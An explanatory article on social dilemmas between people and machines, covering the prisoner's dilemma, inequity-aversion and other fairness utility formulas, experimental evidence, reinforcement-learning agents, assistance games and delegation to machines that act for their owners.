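# What a machine should maximise when its human partner values fairness: social dilemmas between people and machines

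## What makes an interaction a social dilemma?

A social dilemma is a situation in which everyone would do better if everyone cooperated, yet each participant can gain by not cooperating. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, gives climate change as an example. One country's emissions make little difference, so each country has a reason to wait for the others to cut theirs, and if they all wait, the climate keeps warming. Economists and psychologists have studied such situations since the early 1950s with small games that people play for money. These experiments have repeatedly shown that players care about more than their own winnings. Many dislike unequal outcomes and will give up money to avoid them. Machines now take part in such interactions, and their designers have to decide what a machine should maximise when its human partner cares how the gains are split.

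Driving is an everyday case. Two cars meet on a road too narrow for both, and one of them has to pull over and lose time. LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* (2021) describes a version in which the oncoming car is empty and drives itself, and the human driver can give way or push on. Drivers can now meet such cars on real roads. By August 2026 Waymo was deploying driverless taxis to 15 US cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company suspended freeway service in November, which put the fleet back mainly on local roads. A driver who is sure that the robot will brake has little selfish reason to brake first. Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans* that very cautious machines can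 therefore invite more aggressive driving and put everyone at greater risk.

### Games, strategies and equilibria

Game theory is the mathematics of situations like this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as any situation in which at least one party can do the best for itself only by anticipating how others will respond. The parties are called players, and a player's strategy is a plan for every position in which it might have to act. A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against the other players' strategies. When every player's strategy is a best response to the rest, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

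Games differ in how far the players' interests agree. In a zero-sum game, such as noughts and crosses, one player can gain only at the other's expense. In a common-interest game one outcome is best for everybody. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, discuss the barest example, called Hi-Lo. Two players each pick "high" or "low" and get 2 each if both pick high, 1 each if both pick low, and nothing if they differ. Nearly everyone picks high. (Oddly, standard theory cannot explain why, because both picking low is also an equilibrium.)

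Most interactions fall between these extremes. They are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The two drivers both want to avoid a crash, but each wants to be the one who keeps going. A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game in which players who each do what is best for themselves all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

### The prisoner's dilemma

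The best-known social dilemma is the Prisoner's Dilemma, named after a story about two arrested robbers. The police offer each a lighter sentence for informing on the other. Each does better by informing, but if both inform, both serve longer than if both had kept quiet. In the general version, each player chooses to cooperate or to defect. Most researchers use the payoffs that the political scientist Robert Axelrod made popular. Each cell lists Player 1's points first.

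| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each payoff has a conventional letter. T, the temptation, is the 5 for defecting on a cooperator. R, the reward, is the 3 for mutual cooperation. P, the punishment, is the 1 for mutual defection, and S, the "sucker's payoff", is the 0 for cooperating alone. A prisoner's dilemma requires T > R > P > S, and usually also 2R > T + S.

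Suppose both players want only points. If Player 2 cooperates, Player 1 earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Player 2 defects, Player 1 earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection earns Player 1 more in both cases, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperation. Player 2 faces the same payoffs, so both defect and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

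Talking beforehand does not help players of this kind, because promises are not binding and each player still gains by breaking them. Letting Player 2 see Player 1's move before choosing does not help either. Player 2 earns more by defecting whatever Player 1 has done, and Player 1 can work this out and so defects too.

The condition 2R > T + S ensures that two players do better by cooperating steadily than by taking turns exploiting each other. Taking turns would earn each player an average of 2.5 points a round, while steady cooperation earns each of them 3, which is the best the pair can do.

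The prisoner's dilemma is one of several social dilemmas. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) defines a symmetric two-player game as a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if players have at least one of two motives for defecting, greed or fear. Greed exists when T > R, so that a player gains by exploiting a cooperator. Fear exists when P > S, so that it is better to defect than to be the lone cooperator. The prisoner's dilemma has both, with greed worth 2 points and fear worth 1. Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses face, has only greed. The stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare each on their own, has only fear, because a hunter who waits for the stag without help goes hungry.

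Researchers disagree about which games count as social dilemmas. Gold and Colman treat the stag hunt as a common-interest game, because catching the stag is best for both hunters, while Xu and colleagues list it among the dilemmas. Peña and Nöldeke (2023), in *Cooperative dilemmas with binary actions and multiple players*, find "surprisingly little consensus" about what a cooperative dilemma is, especially when there are more than two players.

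### Four other games, and what repetition changes

Experimenters also use four other games a great deal.

- In the **ultimatum game** one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. A refusal leaves both with nothing.
- The **dictator game** takes away the right to refuse. One player simply decides how much to give, so fear of rejection cannot explain a gift.
- In the **trust game** the first player sends some money to the second, the experimenter multiplies it (often by three), and the second player decides how much to send back.
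- The **public goods game** is a prisoner's dilemma for a group. Say four people have 10 points each, and the experimenter doubles whatever they put in a common pot and divides it equally. If all give everything, each ends with 20. But each point given brings its giver only half a point back, so a player who cares only about points gives nothing.

If any of the four games is played only once, a selfish player does best by taking what is on offer. Repetition changes the calculation because today's choice can affect how others behave later. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a partner might cooperate until the player first defects, and then defect for good. Defecting now would earn the player 2 extra points (5 instead of 3) but lose 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). Cooperation is therefore better if the player expects, on average, more than one further round. But if both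 players know which round is the last, both defect in it because their choices can't affect later rounds, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round.

A gentler strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. It did best in Axelrod's computer tournaments, but later work qualified that result, as Baumann notes. More forgiving versions can beat it because they stop a single defection from setting off a long exchange of retaliation.

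Drivers who meet repeatedly on the narrow road can take turns giving way. For *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) recruited 150 pairs of people online to drive small robot cars towards each other along a single lane for ten rounds. Drivers earned up to $1.50 a round for reaching the far end quickly, but leaving the road to let the other car past cut their speed by 75%. With ordinary manual driving, one driver gave way to the other in 34.6% of rounds, but pairs took turns in only 5.3%. When the drivers could send each other the messages "Go ahead" and "Thank you", turn-taking rose to 24.7%.

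Some pairs had cars that swerved automatically at the last moment. Among those without messages, one-sided giving way fell to 4.7%. Turn-taking disappeared, with or without messages. Each condition had only 15 pairs, so the percentages are rough, but the fall is far too large to be due to chance.

Shirado and colleagues explain it by a change in the payoffs. Without the device, two drivers who both go straight crash and earn nothing, so it is worth giving way to a stubborn opponent. With the device, going straight is never worse than swerving, whatever the other driver does, and they describe this as chicken turning into a prisoner's dilemma. The label fits only loosely, because a prisoner's dilemma requires mutual cooperation to earn more than mutual defection (R > P), and in their payoff table both drivers going straight is now at least as good as both swerving. The pair can lose only the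 gain from taking turns, and only if an automatic swerve costs more than half as much as a deliberate one. Still, the device changed the drivers' behaviour by changing the game, without changing anybody's character.

### Material payoff and utility

Many people cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma even when they play it once with a stranger. Part of the reason may be habit, since most dilemmas outside the laboratory are repeated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experimental subjects who cooperate at first and learn after some rounds to defect. People may also cooperate because they care about something besides points. Whether this can "solve" the dilemma depends on what the numbers in the payoff matrix represent.

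The payoffs in a game might be material, meaning the money or points a player receives, or they might be utilities. A utility is a number that represents everything a person cares about in an outcome, which may include the partner's welfare or the fairness of the split. As Gintis (2005) points out, rationality in the economist's thin sense requires only consistent preferences, not selfishness, and preferences about what other people receive can be as consistent as any others.

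If the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 are utilities, they already include any value the player places on fairness. A player who would feel bad about taking 5 while the partner got 0 would not have a utility of 5 for that outcome. Saying that such a player cooperates "out of fairness" therefore counts the same feeling twice, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of solution a disguised way of changing the subject. It gives an example of a prisoner's dilemma with no selfish players, in which one saintly woman wants to feed hungry children in Calcutta and another wants to feed hungry children in Bogotá. An aid agency gives most if both nominate the same city, less if each nominates the other's, and least if each nominates her own. Being kinder to children would not resolve their dilemma.

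If the numbers are money, the matrix alone does not determine which game the players are in. Suppose a person would give up 3 points to avoid finishing with 5 while her partner has 0. The 5 is then worth only 2 to her. She now prefers to cooperate with a cooperator, which gives her 3 rather than 2, but she still defects against a defector, which gives her 1 rather than 0 (or less than 0, if she also resents being behind). If both players feel this way, the outcomes are ordered R > T > P > S and the game is a stag hunt. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, but so is mutual defection, so each player still needs some reason to trust the other. A fair-minded player who thinks her partner is selfish will defect.

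Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, calls the rules together with the money a "game protocol", which becomes a game only when the players' preferences are added. In his small ultimatum protocol, the proposer can split the money 50/50, which ends the interaction, or propose 90/10, which the responder may accept or refuse. If both want only money, the proposer asks for 90% and the responder accepts. In experiments, many proposers offer much more than the minimum and many responders refuse small shares. Researchers at first took this as evidence against game theory's equilibrium predictions. Weibull objects that they had tested several assumptions at once, including that the responder prefers 10% to nothing. If she would rather refuse, and the proposer knows it, the theory predicts the equal split. Each player can rank the protocol's three possible outcomes in six ways, so the same rules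 and payments can produce 36 different games.

The drawback of Weibull's defence is that an analyst who may choose the utilities after seeing the behaviour can explain any behaviour. Saying "she cared about fairness" is informative only when there is separate evidence of how much she cares, and about what. Weibull complains that experimenters specify the rules carefully but then assume the preferences. He also cites evidence that responders react to offers the proposer could have made but did not. If they do, a full list of who got how much may leave out something that matters to them.

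### Reinforcement learning

Many of the machines in this field learn their strategies through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each step a program, called the agent, receives information about the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and then gets a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that sets how likely it is to take each action in each state. Policy-gradient methods, a common family, adjust the policy directly, a little at a time, so that actions that tend to lead to more reward become more likely.

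The agent tries to maximise its reward over the long run, usually measured by the discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the next one, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, an endless run of 3s gives a return of 30, while a single 5 followed by endless 1s gives 14. An agent that trains against the unforgiving partner described earlier can therefore learn to cooperate, provided it tries cooperation often enough to discover the difference. Against a partner that never reacts to what it does, defection earns more in every round, so the same algorithm will learn to defect.

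The designer chooses the reward, which can be the agent's own points, the partner's, the sum of the two, or a formula with a penalty for inequality. When several agents learn at once, each with its own reward, researchers call the setting a Markov game. Learning is harder in this setting because each agent's surroundings change as the others learn. Baumann trained pairs of agents on two-player dilemmas and found that, with no outside incentives, they learned to defect with high probability.

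Real dilemmas seldom involve just one choice between cooperating and defecting. Fishing a lake sustainably, for example, takes many small decisions, none of which is "cooperate". *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) introduced a model for such cases, the sequential social dilemma, which plays out over many steps in a simulated world. Researchers sort policies into cooperative and defecting ones, for instance by how hard each harvests a shared resource. They then run every pairing and enter the average rewards in a two-by-two table. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) counts the world as containing a dilemma if that table satisfies the social dilemma inequalities for some starting states.

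## How can a person's concern for fairness be written down?

Converting money payoffs into utilities requires a formula for how much a person cares about what others receive. Economists and psychologists have proposed several. In most of them, people who are ahead will often give something up for the person behind. The formulas differ in how they treat people who are behind. In some, these people want the other person to have less, while in others they are glad that the other person did well.

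### Envy and guilt

The best-known formula comes from Fehr and Schmidt's *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). If a player receives x and her partner receives y, her utility is

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0).

She starts with her own payoff. If she is behind, she loses α for every point of the gap, and if she is ahead, she loses β for every point. Economists call this inequity aversion, and often call α "envy" and β "guilt". In larger groups the player compares herself with each of the others and averages the penalties, but she ignores inequality among the others. (Builders of learning agents have since borrowed the formula as a training reward.)

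Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α, because earlier research had found that people mind being behind more than being ahead. They also assume that β is at least 0 and less than 1. A player with β = 0.5 does not care whether she keeps a dollar or hands it to a poorer partner. With β = 1 she would throw a dollar away just to shrink her lead, which they think very implausible. They set no upper limit on α. A player who is behind will give up a dollar if her partner then loses at least $2 when α = 1, or at least $1.25 when α = 4.

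The formula treats an equal split as the fair one. This makes sense in a laboratory, where strangers get their roles at random, but less sense when one person has done more of the work. The formula also leaves out people's intentions. Fehr and Schmidt accept that intentions matter, but modelling them needs much harder mathematics.

In the ultimatum game, a responder who gets a share s of the money accepts if s − α(1 − 2s) is at least zero, so s must be at least α/(1 + 2α). With α = 1/3 she wants at least 20%, and with α = 1 at least a third. She accepts half however envious she is. A proposer with β above 0.5 offers half because she prefers an equal split. One with a lower β offers as little as she thinks the responder will accept. These predictions fit the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt collected, in which 71% of 875 offers were between 40% and 50% of the money and fewer than 4% were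 below 20%.

The formula also explains why the same kinds of people accept very unfair results in markets. In an experiment run in four countries, nine proposers competed to make an offer to a single responder, who could take only the highest. Within about six rounds, the responder was getting almost everything. The formula predicts this for any α and β because no proposer can prevent inequality alone, so each would rather outbid the others than lose to them.

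### The prisoner's dilemma with guilt added

With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, an inequity-averse player's utilities are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 | −5α |
| **Player defects** | 5 − 5β | 1 |

The two players score the same as each other when both cooperate or both defect, so the values of those outcomes don't change. When only one defects, the defector finishes 5 points ahead of the cooperator.

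If her partner cooperates, she does at least as well by cooperating when 3 ≥ 5 − 5β, which means β ≥ 0.4. The player described earlier, who would give up 3 points to avoid that outcome, has a β of 0.6. If her partner defects, she defects too, whatever her α. So when both players have a β of 0.4 or more, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium alongside mutual defection, and the dilemma turns into a stag hunt. If only one player does, mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

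How much trust cooperation then requires depends on both weights. Suppose the player thinks that her partner will cooperate with probability q. She should cooperate if

q(5β − 2) ≥ (1 − q)(1 + 5α).

The left side is her expected gain from matching a cooperator, and the right side is her expected loss from trusting a defector. With α = 1 and β = 0.6, she needs to be at least 86% sure her partner will cooperate. Because β cannot exceed α or reach 1, the probability she needs is above two-thirds whatever the weights.

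Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, derives the general conditions. The guilt threshold is (T − R)/(T − S), which is 2/5 here. A player with belief q cooperates if

qβ − (1 − q)α ≥ [(P − S) + qK]/(T − S), where K = (T − R) − (P − S).

In the running game K is 1, and multiplying both sides by 5 and rearranging gives the inequality above. The two derivations agree.

The guilt threshold falls as R, the reward for mutual cooperation, rises. Hashidate cites an experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) in which T was 7, P was 2 and S was 1. As R increased from 3 to 4, 5 and 6, the threshold fell from 0.67 to 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, and cooperation rose from 23% to 34%, 51% and 60%. The guilt formula predicts this rise, but so do most rival formulas, so the result is weak evidence for guilt over the alternatives.

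### How much do people mind inequality?

To make predictions, Fehr and Schmidt needed a distribution of α and β across the population. They assumed that α is 0 for 30% of people, 0.5 for 30%, 1 for 30% and 4 for 10%, and that β is 0 for 30%, 0.25 for 30% and 0.6 for 40%. They chose these values to match behaviour in ultimatum games and labelled them assumptions, but later writers have often treated them as measurements.

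On these numbers 40% of people pass the 0.4 threshold, so two strangers both pass it 16% of the time. Since β cannot exceed α, the people with β = 0.6 must have α = 1 or α = 4. They need to be 86% or 95% sure, respectively, that their partner will cooperate, but they can expect at most 40% of strangers to do so. The model therefore predicts that none of them will cooperate with a stranger when they play the running game once. Yet Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, list cooperation in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas among the established regularities of the field. Either many people overestimate how likely strangers are to cooperate, or they have other reasons to cooperate.

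Cooperation is more likely when one player moves first. A second mover with β = 0.6 copies whatever the first mover did. Even a first mover who cares only about points then cooperates, because the expected payoff is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Fehr and Schmidt cite experiments in which first movers cooperated much more often than players who chose simultaneously.

Their parameter values fit public goods games better. In a typical game with four players, cooperation requires all four to have a β above 0.5, and only 2.6% of random groups meet that condition. In the last round of the experiments they collected, 73% of 1,042 subjects gave nothing, which is less free riding than the formula predicts. When Fehr and Gächter let players pay to punish one another, about 80% contributed everything by the last round. Envy makes cooperation harder when players can't punish,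 because nobody wants to be the only contributor, but it helps when they can, because free riders know that envious contributors will pay to reduce their earnings.

Researchers have since estimated the weights many times. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates from 40 articles and found a mean α of 0.467, with a 95% interval from 0.302 to 0.642, and a mean β of 0.331, with an interval from 0.266 to 0.396. The average person would thus fall just short of the guilt that the running game requires. A correction for publication bias raises the mean β to 0.400, exactly the threshold, so conclusions should not depend heavily on whether the average lies above or below it. The spread matters more for any particular pair, and it is wide both between studies and between people.

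The estimates also contradict one of the original limits, since α was larger than β in only about 40% of the 140 pairs that included both weights. In 57 of 145 cases α was zero or negative, and a negative α means that people who are behind are pleased when the other person gets more. Games against another person yield more envy and less guilt than tasks in which one person chooses a split.

The evidence is mixed on how far a person's weights carry over from one game to another. Hashidate cites evidence that they are stable across games and over time. In other experiments, though, inequity aversion predicted a group's average behaviour much better than the behaviour of individual members.

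### Rival formulas

Social value orientation (SVO) is a simpler measure from psychology of how much weight a person gives to another's payoff relative to her own. As a formula it is

U = x + w · y.

Psychologists estimate the weight w by having people choose among splits between themselves and a stranger, and often report it as an angle. An angle of 0° means caring only about oneself, 45° means weighting both people equally, and a negative angle means wanting the other person to have less. Hashidate bases most of his theory on this formula and suggests using social value orientation (SVO) to measure w.

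In the running game, a player who cooperates with a cooperator loses 2 points and gives her partner 3, so cooperating is worthwhile if w is at least 2/3 (about 34°). If her partner defects, she loses only 1 point by cooperating and gives him 4, so w need only be 1/4 (about 14°). A player with a weight between the two cooperates with defectors and defects on cooperators, because each point she gives up helps a defector more. Two such players are in a game of chicken, whereas two inequity-averse players would be in a stag hunt. Her beliefs also have the opposite effect to those of an inequity-averse player, since the surer she is that her partner will cooperate, the more altruistic she must be to cooperate herself.

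Bolton and Ockenfels (2000) keep the idea of equality but have players compare their own share of the total with an equal share. In a simple two-player version,

U = x − (b/2)(s − ½)², where s = x/(x + y).

Defecting on a cooperator gives a player the whole total, which lowers her utility by b/8, so she cooperates with a cooperator if b is at least 16. For two players, this works much like guilt and envy. It differs in larger groups because a player who gets exactly her fair share is content however unequally the others divide the rest.

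Charness and Rabin (2002) drop equality and assume that people want to raise the total and to help whoever has least. The basic version of their formula is

U = (1 − λ)x + λ[δ · min(x, y) + (1 − δ)(x + y)].

Here λ is the weight on everyone's welfare as opposed to one's own payoff, and δ divides that weight between the worst-off person's payoff and the total. The player cooperates with a cooperator if λ ≥ 2/(3 + 2δ). If welfare means only the total (δ = 0), the threshold is 2/3, as with SVO. If it means only the worst-off person's payoff (δ = 1), the threshold is 0.4, the same as the guilt threshold, because concern for the worst-off in a two-player game is equivalent to guilt without envy.

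Written this way, the two-player models differ mainly in the weight they put on the partner's payoff when the partner is ahead. That weight is negative in Fehr and Schmidt's model, and zero or positive in the Charness–Rabin formula and in SVO (except for competitive people).

All the formulas so far depend only on who gets what. Rabin (1993) proposed instead that people want to be kind to those who are kind to them and to hurt those who hurt them. Kindness in his model runs from negative to positive and depends on how much a player gives the other compared with what she could have given. A slightly simplified version is

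U = x + k · (partner's believed kindness) · (1 + own kindness),

where k sets how many points kindness is worth. In the running game, cooperating counts as a kindness of +½ and defecting as −½. Facing a kind partner, the player gets 3 + 0.75k by cooperating and 5 + 0.25k by defecting, so she cooperates if k is at least 4. Facing an unkind partner she always defects. The model needs beliefs about intentions, and Fehr and Schmidt note that Rabin's version covers only two players who choose simultaneously. Later researchers have used a simpler device, which Nunnari and Pozzi describe. The weight on the partner's payoff shifts when the partner has just been kind or unkind.

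The last group of formulas lets utility depend on how people describe an action. One version is

U = x + γ · N(action),

where N is how right the action seems under its description and γ is how much the player cares. She cooperates with a cooperator if cooperating seems better than defecting by enough to make up for 2 points, and with a defector if it makes up for 1. If N changes when somebody renames the options, so can her choice, although nobody's payoff has changed.

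| What the player cares about, besides her own points | Cooperates with a cooperator if | Cooperates with a defector if |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | never | never |
| Being ahead or behind (α, β) | β ≥ 0.4 | never |
| The partner's points (w) | w ≥ 2/3 | w ≥ 1/4 |
| Her share of the total (b) | b ≥ 16 | never |
| The total and the worst-off (λ, δ) | λ ≥ 2/(3 + 2δ) | λ ≥ 1/(4(1 − δ)), impossible if δ > 3/4 |
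| Returning kindness (k) | k ≥ 4 | never |
| Doing what seems right (γ, N) | γ · (difference in N) ≥ 2 | γ · (difference in N) ≥ 1 |

Seeing someone cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma therefore reveals little about why she did it. A partner who guesses her motive wrongly will mispredict what she does next, for instance after a defection.

### Experiments that tell the formulas apart

Rejections in the ultimatum game are hard to explain with any formula that puts a positive weight on the partner's payoff. A responder who refuses 20% of the money makes both people poorer, which someone who values the total or the worst-off person's payoff has no reason to do. Charness and Rabin deal with this by adding reciprocity, so that people stop caring about those who misbehave. Either envy or retaliation can explain a refusal, but Weibull cites evidence that responders react to offers the proposer could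 have made and did not, which suggests that retaliation plays at least some role.

Choices in which nobody has done anything to anybody remove retaliation from the picture. Engelmann and Strobel (2004) had people choose among ways of dividing money between themselves and two others. Here is a choice of the kind they used, in which the person deciding gets 8 whatever she picks:

| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
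|---|---|---|---|
| Richest person | 16 | 13 | 10 |
| Person deciding | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Poorest person | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 29 | 24 | 19 |

Option A has the largest total and is best for the poorest person. Option B gives the person deciding exactly a third of the total, so it ranks highest under the Bolton–Ockenfels formula. Option C appeals to the envious because it brings the richest person closest to them, and it ranks highest under the guilt-and-envy formula whenever α is above zero and at least as large as β. Engelmann and Strobel found that concern for the total and for the poorest, together with self-interest, could explain most of their data, while some important patterns fit neither inequality formula. But their subjects were students of economics and business, and Fehr, Naef and Schmidt replied in 2006 that such students care unusually strongly about the total.

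Two experiments on punishment reached opposite conclusions, stated in their titles. In *Human punishment is motivated by inequity aversion, not a desire for reciprocity*, Raihani and McAuliffe (2012) paired 560 people recruited online. The first player in each pair started with $0.70 and the second with $0.10, $0.30 or $0.70. The second player could take $0.20 from the first, who could then pay $0.10 to reduce the second player's money by $0.30. Before any punishment, every victim had lost $0.20 and had $0.50 left, but the thief had $0.30, $0.50 or $0.90.

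If people punish to retaliate for a loss, theft should provoke punishment in all three versions. The guilt-and-envy formula predicts punishment only in the third version, where theft leaves the victim with less money than the thief, and only by people whose α is at least 0.5. Overall, 24.4% of first players punished a partner who had taken money and 11.7% punished one who had not, but taking raised the rate only in the third version.

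In that version, though, the victim had both lost money and fallen behind. Marczyk (2017), in *Human punishment is not primarily motivated by inequality*, separated the two. He told 309 participants that another player had taken 20 of their points, destroyed 20 of their points, or gained 20 points while theirs stayed the same. Participants could then deduct 30 points from that player without losing any themselves.

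| What the other player did | Participant still ahead | Both equal | Participant behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took 20 points | 39% punished | 47% | 75% |
| Destroyed 20 points | 53% | 51% | 63% |
| Gained 20 points harmlessly | 19% | 14% | 18% |

The first row repeats the 2012 pattern. The last row is a serious problem for envy as an explanation. Players who had fallen behind had 100 points against the other player's 120, and a deduction would have cut the other's total to 90. They could have turned a deficit of 20 into a lead of 10 without losing any points, so anyone with an α above zero (and β no larger than α) should have made the deduction, but only 18% did. The middle column is also a problem. After a theft that left both players with 80 points, punishing created inequality, yet 47% punished.

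The other player was fictitious and everyone received the same payment, so the percentages are not a guide to behaviour with real money at stake. The differences between the rows are still good evidence that people punish harm, and that they punish theft more readily when it leaves them with less than the thief. In an earlier experiment, people paid to reduce the incomes of others who had just been lucky, but Marczyk suggests that they expected the rich players to be stingy later in the same game.

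People may dislike having less than others without wanting to punish anyone for it. Diaz, Houser and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating Social Preferences Using Stated Satisfaction*, asked subjects how satisfied they were with various payments, keeping each subject's own payment fixed while changing another person's. The answers supported the guilt-and-envy formula, so it may describe how people feel about a division better than it predicts what they will do about it.

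Some results count against every formula based only on payoffs. Capraro and colleagues describe a dictator game by List (2007) in which the dictator had $10, the recipient had $5, and the dictator could give the recipient up to $5. About 70% gave something, most often $2.50. When List also let dictators take $1 from the recipient, only 20% did, but the most common choice became giving nothing. If people cared only about the final amounts, adding an option that most of them reject should not change how they rank the others. The option to take money probably changed what giving nothing meant, from the meanest choice available to a fairly decent one.

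Words can have the same effect. People cooperate at different rates in a prisoner's dilemma depending on whether it is called "the community game" or "the Wall Street game". In another experiment, people chose between an equal division and one with a larger total, and they picked the equal one more often when it was labelled "more fair". Some experiments found that dictators are more generous when the money starts with the recipient and they must decide how much to take, but several others did not. The review concludes that wording matters most when it brings a moral rule to mind. A person's α and β therefore depend partly on the situation in which they are measured.

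### Cooperation around the world

The largest study of how often people cooperate is *Homo cooperans* (2026), by Andre, Boneva, Chopra and Falk, published in *Science*. It covers 101,123 people in 125 countries, and about two-thirds of them chose to cooperate.

In the United States version, given in the replication instructions of Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2026), each person could take either $100 or $70. If that person and a randomly matched partner both took $70, the researchers would donate $400 to fight global warming. Only people selected by a lottery were actually paid, and in some countries the choice was hypothetical.

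Inequity aversion cannot explain why anyone took the $70. If the partner takes $70, taking $100 puts a player $30 ahead and is worth 100 − 30β, which is more than 70 for any β below 1. If the partner takes $100, taking $70 leaves the player behind. A player's choice also doesn't change what the partner is paid. The people who cooperated must have cared about the climate, or about doing their part. Someone who expects two-thirds of others to cooperate should take the $70 if a donated dollar is worth at least 11 cents to her. The study shows that most people will give something up for a common cause, but it does not measure how much they mind having more than a partner.

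People in the study generally underestimated how many others would cooperate, and a short message correcting the mistake raised cooperation.

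## Is an interaction between a person and a machine a social dilemma?

So far, both players in the running game have been people who could keep the points they earned. If a machine replaces one of them, its points may go to a person or may exist only as numbers in a program. Nobody is worse off merely because a number is low, so whether the game is still a social dilemma depends on whose interests are at stake. Suppose Ann plays the machine. Its points might go to her, to somebody else, or to nobody, and in any of these cases she might care how its score compares with hers.

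### A machine that works for Ann

If the machine's objective is Ann's payoff, it ignores its own payoff. Ann gets more when it cooperates, whatever she does (3 rather than 0, or 5 rather than 1), so it cooperates. She defects and gets 5, the best possible outcome by her standard and therefore by the machine's. A score of 5 to 0 would be exploitation between two people, but here neither party has lost anything. Ann and the machine have a common interest, so there is no dilemma.

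The difficulty in this case is that the machine may not know what Ann wants. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed a model of this problem that researchers now usually call an assistance game. A person and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises them as it watches the person act. It does not adopt the person's desires as its own, so if it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it should bring her some without coming to want coffee itself.

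In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose her θ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. If she were alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that assumes she chooses as she would alone, and starts with every θ equally likely, concludes from two paperclips that θ lies between 0.5 and 1. It estimates θ at 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04 but shows the robot that she is nearly indifferent. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each is better for her whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

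Ann may therefore do best by acting differently from how she would alone, because her behaviour also teaches the machine. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer must find incentives for an employee with desires of his own. In an assistance game the robot has no rival desires, so anything that goes wrong comes from missing information or poor coordination. Coordination matters because there may be several equally good ways to work together, and the person and the robot have to settle on the same one. The model covers one person, and the paper leaves open what a robot should do for several people with competing aims.

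### A machine that works for somebody else

Now suppose the machine belongs to Ben, who keeps the points it earns. If it maximises those points, Ann and Ben are in the original prisoner's dilemma, even if Ben is not present when his machine plays. The machine and Ann both defect, so Ann and Ben each get 1 point instead of 3.

Commercial machines are often in this position. Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues observe in *Human-machine social systems* (2024) that firms typically design market algorithms to benefit their owner, without regard for other traders or the stability of the market. This can be harder to see when the machine is friendly. In CASSIS's *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson discuss AI "co-workers", most of which will probably belong to the employer. They argue that such a machine may choose its own means, but some human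 always chooses its ends, and that human's interests may differ from those of the person working with it. Ann may therefore think of the machine as her assistant when it is serving her employer's interests.

If Ann also sends a machine, nobody plays in person. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) analyses this case using two games, one with the payoffs the machines pursue and one with the payoffs their owners care about. It distinguishes failures of control from failures of cooperation. Control fails when a self-driving car takes the motorway although its passenger wanted the scenic road. If two cars each take the road their own passenger wants and cause a traffic jam, control is perfect but cooperation has failed.

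They prove that even if each owner has perfect control of their own machine, the owners can end up almost as badly off as possible. In the running example, if both machines faithfully maximise their owners' points, the average payoff is 1 when it could have been 3. That loss of 2 points is 40% of the difference between the worst payoff (0) and the best (5). If the payoffs were 101, 100, 1 and 0 instead, the machines would still defect, and the loss would be 98% of the difference.

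A machine can also act more selfishly than its owner would. Suppose Ben has a guilt weight β of 0.6, so that he would have returned Ann's cooperation, but the manufacturer built his machine to maximise points. If Ann knows this, she defects, and both lose the gains they might have made if Ben had played himself. But delegation can also make people's play fairer or more cooperative. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites experiments in which people bargained more fairly when they acted through a programmed agent, and others in which delegation raised cooperation in public goods games. Tsvetkova and colleagues likewise cite evidence that people would design a machine to be more cooperative than they are themselves. Whether a machine acts selfishly for its owner therefore depends on what the owner or the manufacturer tells it to maximise.

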